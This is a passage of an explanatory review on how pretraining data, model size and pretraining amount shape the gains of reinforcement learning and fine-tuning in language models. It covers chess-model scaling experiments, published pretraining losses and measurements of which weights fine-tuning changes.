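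The final recipe trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion tokens from one of three mixtures. This raised its MATH-500 accuracy before reinforcement learning from 7.4% to between 25.8% and 31.4%. The mixture with long solutions gave the lowest of those scores, yet after reinforcement learning it produced the best 3-billion-parameter model, which roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B. In a separate run, checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the later one gained more from it.

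A model can therefore overcome weak initial pretraining, at least in mathematics and with enough data. This does not contradict the result of Akter and colleagues, who tried a much smaller remedy. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long solutions in the best mixture, so this stage was partly distillation. Wang and colleagues also chose question sets that resembled their benchmarks, after finding that less similar ones helped less. Llama may therefore have caught up with Qwen less in general than it did on those benchmarks.

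### Four habits that reinforcement learning can build on

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for something more specific than mathematical text. They trained the same two 3-billion-parameter base models on Countdown, the number puzzle, with PPO. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. The researchers counted four habits in the models' answers:

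- Verification means checking a result, as in "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high".
- Backtracking means giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- Backward chaining means working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides 75.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its use of verification and backtracking grew as its scores rose. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, then gave it the same reinforcement learning, after which it matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on meaningless filler of the same length as the real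 solutions, left Llama's score at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help.

Those solutions were specific to the puzzle, so the researchers also tried ordinary mathematical text. They sorted web documents by whether the habits appeared in them, which was rare even on mathematical pages. Another model rewrote both groups in the same question, thought and answer format. The researchers then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. During reinforcement learning on Countdown, the Llama trained on documents with the habits improved about as much as Qwen, while the one trained on documents without them improved little.

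Here pretraining had to supply a way of searching for answers, not the answers themselves. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two, which were less useful for this puzzle. The training amplified existing behaviour, though this may let a model reach solutions it would otherwise almost never find. A small amount of the right material was enough to change the result, as with the 1% of school problems in the synthetic arithmetic experiments.

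*OctoThinker* used more than 26,000 times as many tokens for a similar repair, probably because the tasks differ. Countdown needs only simple arithmetic and a good search, while competition problems also require a lot of mathematics that a model cannot learn from a few million tokens. Gandhi and colleagues measured success only on Countdown, so their result does not show that the habits alone would have been enough on other tasks.

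### Starting with abstract data

Some of the data that improves later reasoning contains no facts or ordinary language. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained models on sequences generated by short programs. In one task, the sequence lists operations on a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be removed. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", the model has to output the pile from top to bottom, which is C, A. Other tasks are to sort symbols, remove duplicates or balance brackets.

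Models trained first on just 2.1 million tokens of abstract data, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the text that followed, predicted ordinary language, code and mathematics better than models that started from random weights. They reached the same loss as the baseline with only 55% as much ordinary text or 67% as much code. For mathematics, they needed 86% as much text, after a somewhat longer warm-up. Adding more abstract data did not always help more. The benefit persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

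Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the benefit came from the attention weights or the MLP weights. They kept one set from the warm-up, reset all other weights to random values and continued training. In one test, a two-layer model had to look up an item in a list of 30 pairs. Without a warm-up, it was right 11% of the time. After a warm-up on removing duplicates, it was right 19% of the time when it kept all the weights, but 89% when it kept only the attention weights. The MLP weights from the warm-up evidently interfered with the lookup task.

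On real text, keeping only the attention weights from the warm-up helped most with pure code, and keeping only the MLP weights helped most with ordinary language. Keeping both worked best for code with comments and for mathematics in words. A model that combined attention weights from one warm-up task with MLP weights from another averaged 89% across four algorithmic tests, compared with 57% without any warm-up. These tests show which starting weights help later training, but not where a finished model carries out its reasoning.

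In a follow-up, a warm-up on the stack task improved reasoning without lowering the loss on web text. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on the stack task for about 1% of their training tokens, then on web text and on questions that require linking several facts. The warm-up raised scores on MuSiQue, a benchmark of such questions, by up to 3.9 points, measured by overlap with the correct answer. The loss on web text was about the same in the smaller model and slightly worse in the larger one.

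The stack task helped most when it came first, less when the researchers inserted it partway through pretraining, and not at all when it came at the end. The early benefit persisted at every checkpoint they tested, up to 2.7 billion tokens of web text. Mid-training improved Llama even though it came late, but it taught mathematics directly, whereas the stack task seems to give the model a better starting point for learning from text.

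The exact structure of the task mattered too. When the researchers kept the vocabulary and input sequences the same but replaced the stack with a queue, which removes the oldest item instead of the newest, the benefit disappeared and scores on the question benchmarks fell below those of models with no warm-up. Similarly, in the rewrite-grammar experiment, the order of contractions in pretraining mattered as well as their number. Nobody has yet explained why a stack prepares a model to link facts and a queue does not. It is also unclear whether such a short warm-up would still matter after trillions of tokens.

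### Which data helps which task

The benefits of reasoning data in pretraining varied widely between subjects. These are the scores of two of the 8-billion-parameter models of Akter and colleagues before any fine-tuning:

| Benchmarks | No reasoning data | Large, varied reasoning data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.2 | 75.6 |
| Science | 47.1 | 54.4 |
| Programming | 40.9 | 49.9 |
| Common sense and reading | 75.6 | 76.5 |

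More than half of the added data was mathematics, which helps explain the largest gain. Common-sense performance barely changed, although the added data also covered general reasoning.

Developers have long suspected that code teaches reasoning beyond programming, because a program spells out every step. Ruis and colleagues found that passages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, had some of the highest influence scores for reasoning ten times as often as chance would predict, and other code twice as often, which seems to support this. But both were similarly over-represented among the most harmful passages, and Lee and colleagues found that this pattern can occur without a clear net benefit.

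Retraining gives better evidence, at least for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset, then gave both the same brief arithmetic training. The code model solved 130 of 200 test problems and the web-text model solved 26. Removing calculations written as code from the arithmetic training data did no more harm than removing random passages. Pretraining on code seems to have prepared the model to learn arithmetic rather than taught it the calculations.

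Adding code may also weaken some abilities. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared pretraining mixtures in which code made up 25%, 35% or 45% of the data. In models with 1 billion parameters, a larger share of code went with lower scores on two tests of everyday physical situations, HellaSwag (a correlation of −0.94) and PIQA (−0.77). Scores on social reasoning and some other common-sense tests rose slightly, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. With only nine mixtures, the positive correlations could easily be due to chance. The negative ones are less likely to be, but they don't prove that code itself does harm, because more code also meant less of everything else.

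For programming, pretraining data most like the target code works best. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of the pretraining data and recommends giving most of that share to the most similar source, with a limited amount of synthetic exercises. An automatic scheduler that chose data based on loss cut that source to under 5% and did worse than all three comparable fixed mixtures.

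Including code in fine-tuning data helps with more than programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared fine-tuning 14 base models on code, on ordinary language and on an equal mix of the two. Code or the mix gave the best results on 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding and on 64% of language tasks. According to the influence scores in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), hard examples of both mathematics and code contributed most to mathematical reasoning, while easy programming tasks contributed most to programming.

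Shinnick and colleagues found that another kind of data, which gave the model practice with a stack, helped with some questions that link several facts. It helped when each step depended on the one before, as in asking where the director of a certain film was born. It brought no consistent gain when the model had to look up two separate facts and compare them, as in asking which of two films came out first.

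## Changing model size and the amount of pretraining

A developer can also keep the same mix of data and pretrain for longer, or build a larger model. Testing how these choices affect later reinforcement learning requires taking dozens of models through every stage of training, which is far too expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies chess models instead, because small models can learn to play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

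### Training small models on chess

The team wrote each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special events such as check or castling. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. For pretraining, they collected 54 billion tokens, or about 13.5 billion moves, from games people played on the website Lichess in 2022. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 design for models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models learned to predict the next token of these games, which included no commentary or explanation.

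Fine-tuning used chess puzzles with one correct solution each. For each SFT example, a pretrained model generated several possible continuations of the game. A program merged continuations that started with the same moves into a tree, wrote out the branches one after another and added the correct solution at the end. The models learned to write such a trace before choosing a move, so their chains of thought consist entirely of chess moves. In the last stage, GRPO, the model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise, while a program played the opponent's moves.

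The team deleted every pretraining game that contained a position from the puzzles, so the models could not have memorised the answers during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math, by contrast, seems to have memorised the answers to many MATH-500 problems during its pretraining.

Reinforcement learning started from models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each saved after different amounts of pretraining. There were 36 combinations, and each run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The test set had 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The models rarely solved puzzles at the hardest level, so the average scores exclude that level.

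### One formula for both stages

The researchers summarised the results in a formula that they call a joint pretraining–RL scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, and L is the pretraining loss on human games that the model had not trained on. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference value for C, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ operations, the top of the range they studied.

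The first term, f(L), is the score the formula predicts after 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning. The second term adjusts that score for other amounts of reinforcement learning, and g is the number of points gained each time the amount grows tenfold. If f(L) is 50% and g is 6 points, the predicted score is 38% after 10¹⁸ operations, 44% after 10¹⁹ and 50% after 10²⁰.

Pretraining loss predicted the first term very well. The rank correlation between loss and fitted score was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰, with lower loss going with a higher score. The −0.99 calls for some caution because the scores of runs that used less than 10²⁰ operations were extrapolated to that point from a fitted line. Loss was a weaker predictor of how well a model did after SFT alone.

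The rate of improvement, g, grew with the amount of pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84. Larger models also improved slightly faster than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens, but the number of tokens mattered more. The researchers checked the formula by predicting each run from the others, and the predictions were good if they supplied the model's actual pretraining loss.

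More pretraining therefore raised the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and made it rise faster as that amount grew. This seems to conflict with the synthetic arithmetic experiments of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, where the largest gain came from a base model with incomplete pretraining. The results probably differ because the models had different amounts of room to improve. The chess researchers fitted the formula to puzzles that none of their models had come close to mastering. On easy puzzles, the strongest models had little left to gain, and their measured rate of improvement fell.

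The formula also explains why extra pretraining can seem to stop improving results after fine-tuning. Loss falls more slowly as pretraining continues, so the score that depends on it also rises more slowly. Such a plateau doesn't mean that long pretraining has made the model harder to fine-tune.

### Dividing a budget between the stages

For a fixed model size and compute budget, more pretraining leaves less compute for reinforcement learning. At small budgets, the best chess results came from using nearly all the compute for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

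The logarithm in the formula accounts for much of this. If g is 6 points, doubling the amount of reinforcement learning always adds 1.8 points. Raising its share of the budget from 5% to 10% reduces the computing power for pretraining by about 5%, while raising it from 30% to 60% produces the same gain but reduces pretraining by 43%. How much that reduction hurts performance depends on how much the model is still learning from pretraining. A small model on a large budget is learning little by then, so it can give up more pretraining.

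The researchers then combined their formula with the Chinchilla law, which predicts pretraining loss from model size and tokens, to estimate results for models they had not trained, with up to 2 billion parameters. For each size and budget, they compared 400 ways to divide the computing power. Reinforcement learning's ideal share was about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, at the budgets where each size first became the best choice. The ideal amount of pretraining data did not depart systematically from the Chinchilla law, so planning for reinforcement learning did not change the best balance between model size and data.

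These shares apply only to pass@1. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning helped the 20-million-parameter model a good deal at first, but scores for the larger models stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same computing power on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in released models, but here the researchers could also see what more pretraining would have achieved instead.

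The shares also measure arithmetic operations, not time or money. Reinforcement learning generates text one token at a time, which generally uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining does, so its share of computing time would be larger than its share of operations.

### Where the straight line stops

Scores cannot keep rising by 6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, because the model in the example above would pass 100% at about 10²⁸ operations. Earlier work on reinforcement learning describes an S-shaped curve that flattens at a ceiling, and the chess researchers' formula is a straight-line approximation to the part before the curve flattens. Only the 20-million-parameter model had runs long enough to estimate its ceiling, which was higher when pretraining loss was lower.

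This limits how far developers of large models can apply the study's results. More reinforcement learning is a good use of a larger budget when a model is far below its ceiling, but when it is close, more pretraining may be better because it raises the ceiling. The best share for reinforcement learning could therefore stop rising, or fall, at budgets larger than those the researchers tested. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning now use 55% of the computing power at two leading companies. That fits the direction of the chess results, but the formula cannot be used to confirm that 55% is sensible.

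In chess, reinforcement learning brought little improvement when it began after too little pretraining, whereas Bansal and colleagues got useful gains on school word problems by applying it to early checkpoints of a language model. The amount of pretraining needed evidently depends on the task.

### Which moves became more likely

Chess also let the researchers examine closely how reinforcement learning changes a model's choices. In any position, they could list every legal move and calculate its probability before and after training. The model writes a trace before choosing a move, and different traces lead to different moves, so they averaged each move's probability over 128 traces per position.

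They first tested whether reinforcement learning simply sharpens the model's preferences, which would mean

p_after(move) ∝ p_before(move)^α

for some α greater than 1. With α = 2, three moves at 50%, 30% and 20% would become about 66%, 24% and 11%. On average, the models did sharpen their preferences, and more so as training continued. But the formula fitted only moderately well, and the best value of α varied a great deal from one position to another.

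The researchers therefore sorted positions by what happened to the correct move, and three outcomes stood out:

| Outcome | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | the correct move is among the model's top three | it becomes more likely |
| Discovery | the correct move has a probability below 5% | it enters the top three |
| Reinforced error | the correct move is outside the top three | it stays outside, and the model's favourite wrong move becomes more likely |

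On easy puzzles, amplification was by far the most common of the three. On harder ones, discoveries and reinforced errors both became more frequent. This helps explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 barely changes, since a model that becomes able to solve some puzzles through discovery but loses its remaining chance of solving others may solve about the same number in 16 attempts. Yang found similar reinforced errors in released models.

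Whether the discoveries count as new abilities depends on how many steps a solution needs. A model that plays the right move 4% of the time will almost certainly find it within 128 attempts, so on a one-move puzzle the discovery amplifies an existing ability. If a puzzle needs five such moves in a row, the model would find the whole solution only about once in ten million attempts.

Sharpening a model's preferences among single moves never changes their order, so it cannot lift a move past others into the top three. The chess analysis therefore rules out this simplest version of the amplification view. The discoveries could still come from sharpening preferences among whole responses, each made up of a trace and a move. In the earlier example of power sampling, favouring the most likely complete solution reversed the order of the two possible first steps.

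In runs with the 20- and 50-million-parameter models, reinforcement learning improved how the models proposed and selected moves much more than how far ahead they could plan. In their traces, the models considered more alternatives at each point, but the greatest depth they looked ahead stayed about the same. The moves they considered for both sides got better. The correct move appeared in the trace more often, and the models became better at choosing the best of the moves they had considered. They still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves.

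### A test in mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds for language, the same team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They fine-tuned 14 versions of the model, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens, on worked solutions, then trained each with reinforcement learning on school and competition problems. As before, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rate of improvement rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

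The mathematics experiment supports the general pattern but tests less of the formula than the chess runs do. All 14 versions come from one model of one size, so more pretraining always came with lower loss, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The chess runs separate them at least partly, because models of different sizes could reach similar losses with different amounts of data. The mathematics experiment also reports only pass@1, so it does not show whether more reinforcement learning would fail to improve results over many attempts, as it did in chess.

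The match between loss and later performance also assumes that the pretraining data stays the same. Models with equal loss can differ in coverage, and the two collections of mathematical web pages in *OctoThinker* prepared a model very differently for reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore a good measure of progress within one training run but less useful for choosing between datasets. Within a single run, the *OctoThinker* results do fit the chess formula, since the later of two checkpoints with similar scores gained more from reinforcement learning.

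### What small models get from worked traces

The value of worked traces in SFT depended on model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares training chess models on correct moves alone with training them on a trace followed by the moves. Training on moves alone raised pass@1 at every model size, but its benefit for pass@16 shrank as models grew. In larger models, traces gave better pass@16 results, especially on hard puzzles. These models could use the traces to reach a wider range of correct solutions. The study used traces at every size to keep the comparison consistent, so the smallest models may have started reinforcement learning after a less suitable form of SFT.

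These traces were also unusually easy to imitate, because they came from another model pretrained on the same games. Small language models are often trained on long solutions from a much stronger model, written in a style far from their own. Huan and colleagues found that the smaller version of s1.1 got worse at reasoning outside mathematics, which may reflect this difficulty. A small model may therefore perform poorly because the examples do not suit its size, even if they work well for a larger model.

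### Whether larger models reason in a different way

A larger model's higher scores don't show whether it reasons differently or just makes fewer mistakes. Anderson (2026) claims in *The Geometry of Thought* that size restructures reasoning differently in each subject. Anderson recorded the last-layer activations of two Meta models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as they wrote more than 25,000 chains of thought in law, science, mathematics and programming. Anderson then counted how many directions were needed to describe 95% of the variation in these activations.

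For law, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. For science it barely changed, from 237 to 235, and for mathematics it was 501 in both. For programming, the activations formed more distinct clusters in the larger model. Anderson concludes that legal reasoning "crystallizes" with size, while scientific and mathematical reasoning stay "liquid".

Two models are too few to support this. They come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as size. With only two sizes, a gradual change also looks the same as a sudden one, so the comparison cannot identify the "phase transitions" that Anderson describes. The value 501 is also suspicious because it appears for law in the small model and for mathematics in both. If the calculation could not return a value above about 501, the result for mathematics would not show whether its structure changed.

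Anderson also reports that, in all subjects and both models, the change in activations from one token to the next tends to point away from the previous change, with an average similarity of about −0.4. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation in how transformers reason, but unrelated activations would produce nearly the same number. Two successive changes share an activation, which is added in the first and subtracted in the second, so the expected correlation is −0.5 when activations are independent and vary equally. Others could repeat the study's measurements on a series of models from one family, but the study does not show that size changes reasoning in the way it claims.

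### Pretraining loss in the largest models

The chess formula predicts a score from pretraining loss at a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. Commercial developers vary both the loss and the amount of reinforcement learning, and until recently outsiders could see neither. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the same average negative logarithm that training minimises (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

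According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These differences look small because the figure is an averaged logarithm. A value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token, 0.91 to 40% and 0.76 to 47%. Most tokens of code are easy to predict, so the improvement may be concentrated in the few that are hard.

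The reply from Anthropic includes several comparisons between loss and an index of overall capability called AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the two models have almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It still scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which suggests that better pretraining also helped.

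These comparisons are consistent with the second term of the chess formula, since models with equal loss can differ widely after different amounts of reinforcement learning. They do not test the formula, because the companies have not disclosed how much computing power they used for each model's reinforcement learning. The reasoning models also write long chains of thought before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from using more computation per question. Pretraining loss cannot reflect this because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, and overfeed.news reports that OpenAI itself says chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower it.

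### How much progress the loss leaves out

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve at a fixed loss. For *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, the analysis covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov computed the loss of each base model on texts that appeared after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in how the models divide text into tokens, and fitted

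capability = a + b · (base model's loss) + c · (release date)

with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as the measure of capability. The fit explained 90% of the variation. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) was therefore invisible in the loss.

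That half should not be credited entirely to reinforcement learning, because the release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time, including better SFT data, distillation from stronger models and longer chains of thought. Pretraining data may also have improved in ways that prepared models for reinforcement learning without lowering their loss, as some of the experiments on smaller models suggest. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to closed models.

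The measure also has technical weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Another objection is that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov found that this made little difference for open models, which gave much the same results on code, web pages and other text. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, as oaoage explains.

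Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. General measures of capability did not start improving faster at the same point. To explain this, the evaluation group METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with a better base might then gain less from a long chain of thought than its predecessor did, and its overall score would improve less than the drop in loss suggests.

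A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the acceleration. It points to reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and suggests that the company then solved the problem and applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch before 2026 was unusual, and the steep fall after it was partly catching up.

Kaplan writes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is much less useful for forecasting particular abilities. Pachocki could not say at which loss OpenAI's models would begin to produce new mathematics until they had done so, and Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

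## Measuring which weights fine-tuning changes

When developers publish a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, researchers can subtract one set from the other to see exactly what training changed. Strengthening an existing ability might take a smaller change than adding a new one. Reinforcement learning does seem to change surprisingly few weights, but this is partly because of how computers store numbers.

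### Few changed weights, spread everywhere

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models with the versions they started from. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. The highest figures come from preference tuning, which they include under reinforcement learning. For the four models that learned from their own attempts, the range was 68.5% to 86%, with the top figure from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps.

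The updates from reinforcement learning changed few weights but had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can alter a matrix's output. An update can have high rank even if it changes few weights. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix affects 0.02% of the weights, but the change has the maximum rank of 4,096. By contrast, adding the same row of numbers to every row has a rank of only 1, although it changes all 16.8 million weights.

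Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start, freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. Over 90% of the weights in each new model matched the original result to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. In the mathematics run, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original run. Freezing these weights should make little difference, because the researchers had used the finished models from the first runs to choose them, and they would hardly have moved anyway.

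The source of the training text mattered more than the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference tuning on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues also linked forgetting to how far the training text was from what the model would have written.

### Steps that disappear in rounding

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 0.000003, and Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly that amount per step, regardless of the gradient's size. One such step is too small to change a weight stored as 0.02, because the result rounds back to the same value. The stored value changes only after about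 20 steps in the same direction, when the weight has moved halfway to the next value.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured weight changes during reinforcement learning in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each training step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after rounding. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made the training runs unstable, so reinforcement learning cannot simply take larger steps. SFT usually takes larger steps, so rounding erases fewer of its changes.

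This affects even well-matched comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT. Later measurements of Huan and colleagues' two 14-billion-parameter models showed that 68.3% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 18.8% after SFT. But SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher. A step 50 times larger than the one in the example would be 0.00015, which is more than the gap between neighbouring values near 0.02.

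Rounding cannot be the full explanation, because it determines how large a change must be to become visible, but not which weights change that much. The 99% figure describes a single step, and training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, where small steps add up. A run of several hundred steps gives a weight enough time to move 20 steps in one direction. If its stored value is unchanged at the end, most of its steps must have been smaller than the learning rate or cancelled each other out.

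### A stricter count

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already argued that rounding exaggerates a real pattern. They also found a fault in the earlier count, which used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001. Near 0.0005, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only about 0.000004 apart, so a weight can move two places and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same. By this stricter test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%.

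The choice of test makes a large difference for individual models. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed tolerance and found that 77% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B were unchanged, whereas Zhu's team found 54%. The results for SFT and reinforcement learning also overlap more than the ranges suggest. Wu and colleagues measured one SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement learning model with only 47%. The lowest figures in Zhu's count, 36% and 38%, are for the two ProRL models, which had unusually long and varied training.

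According to Zhu and colleagues, Shenfeld's team found that the sparsity mostly disappears when weights are stored in 32-bit format, while task performance stays about the same. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't depend on leaving most weights unchanged.

### Changes away from the principal directions

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. It can be split into simple channels, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output with a certain strength. The patterns of the strongest channels are the matrix's principal directions. If one channel has a strength of 10 and another has a strength of 0.1, rotating the first channel's patterns by a small angle changes the output far more than rotating the second's by the same angle.

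In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely rotated the principal directions of the weight matrices and left their strengths almost the same, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The individual weights that contribute most to the strongest directions also changed less often under reinforcement learning than chance would predict. They argue that each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's behaviour only slightly, which favours changes along weaker directions, where a change of a given size has less effect.

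Some of this evidence has a simpler explanation than pretrained structure guiding the updates. A small update turns the principal directions only a little, whatever its direction. The weights behind the strongest channels are also often large, and because stored values are rounded, a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. In one test, the researchers rewrote two layers in different coordinates without altering what the layers computed. Training then changed different positions in those layers than in an ordinary run. The researchers take this as proof that the pretrained structure guides the updates, but the new coordinates also changed which weights were small, so rounding could have produced the same result.

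Their training experiments are more convincing. When they trained only the half of the weights most involved in the strongest channels, the model learned more slowly and ended up worse. When they trained the other half plus the small weights in the first half, about 70% of the total, the run closely followed ordinary training. They also tested PiSSA, which trains the principal directions, and found no clear gain over a standard alternative. Training with PiSSA often collapsed at higher learning rates.

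### Do different runs make the same changes?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread about evenly over the layers, while Wu and colleagues reported that most updates fell in the intermediate layers. These findings are largely compatible, because Wu and colleagues use "intermediate layers" to mean everything between the embedding, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the output head, which turns the final list into probabilities. Within that range, the amount of change hardly depended on depth. SFT also changed mainly these layers, but it altered the output head much more than reinforcement learning did. These counts don't measure how much each layer matters for mathematics, because a layer with few changes could still be essential.

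Separate fine-tuning runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that different teams had trained on different data. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

Two runs can change the same weights in different directions. If one run raises two weights by the same amount, and another raises the first and lowers the second by equal amounts, the two changes are at right angles. Wu and colleagues found that the updates from different reinforcement learning runs were nearly at right angles in every layer. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the runs seem to have little in common beyond which weights they change.

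This may be why such models combine badly. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning scored 76.3% on average on a mathematics benchmark. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model they both started from. The same procedure worked better on two SFT models, which scored 58.5% on average and produced a merged model that scored 71.9%. But one of the two had scored only 45.5%, and the merged model was barely better than the other, so averaging may mostly have repaired the damage to the weaker model.

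### Improving a model with random noise

If runs can succeed through unrelated changes, there must be many ways to improve a pretrained model without changing its weights much. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) looked for them by adding a little random noise to all the weights in each of thousands of copies of a model, then testing every copy on a small set of problems. They kept the best 50 copies and combined their answers to new problems by voting. This was competitive with PPO and GRPO on several tasks, although voting also improves the results of those methods.

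Random weight changes that improved performance on a task were very rare around small models and much more common around large, well-pretrained ones. On the number puzzle Countdown, the method failed with a model of 0.1 billion parameters and began to produce large gains at around 1.5 billion. Without pretraining, it scored near zero at every size. Changes that helped on one task tended to hurt on others, so the improved copies were mostly specialists. On some tasks, most small changes help, which Gan and Isola suggest could partly explain why training with random rewards sometimes works.

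Many of the gains were superficial. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 percentage points by putting answers it already had into the required format and 12.3 points by solving problems it had previously got wrong.

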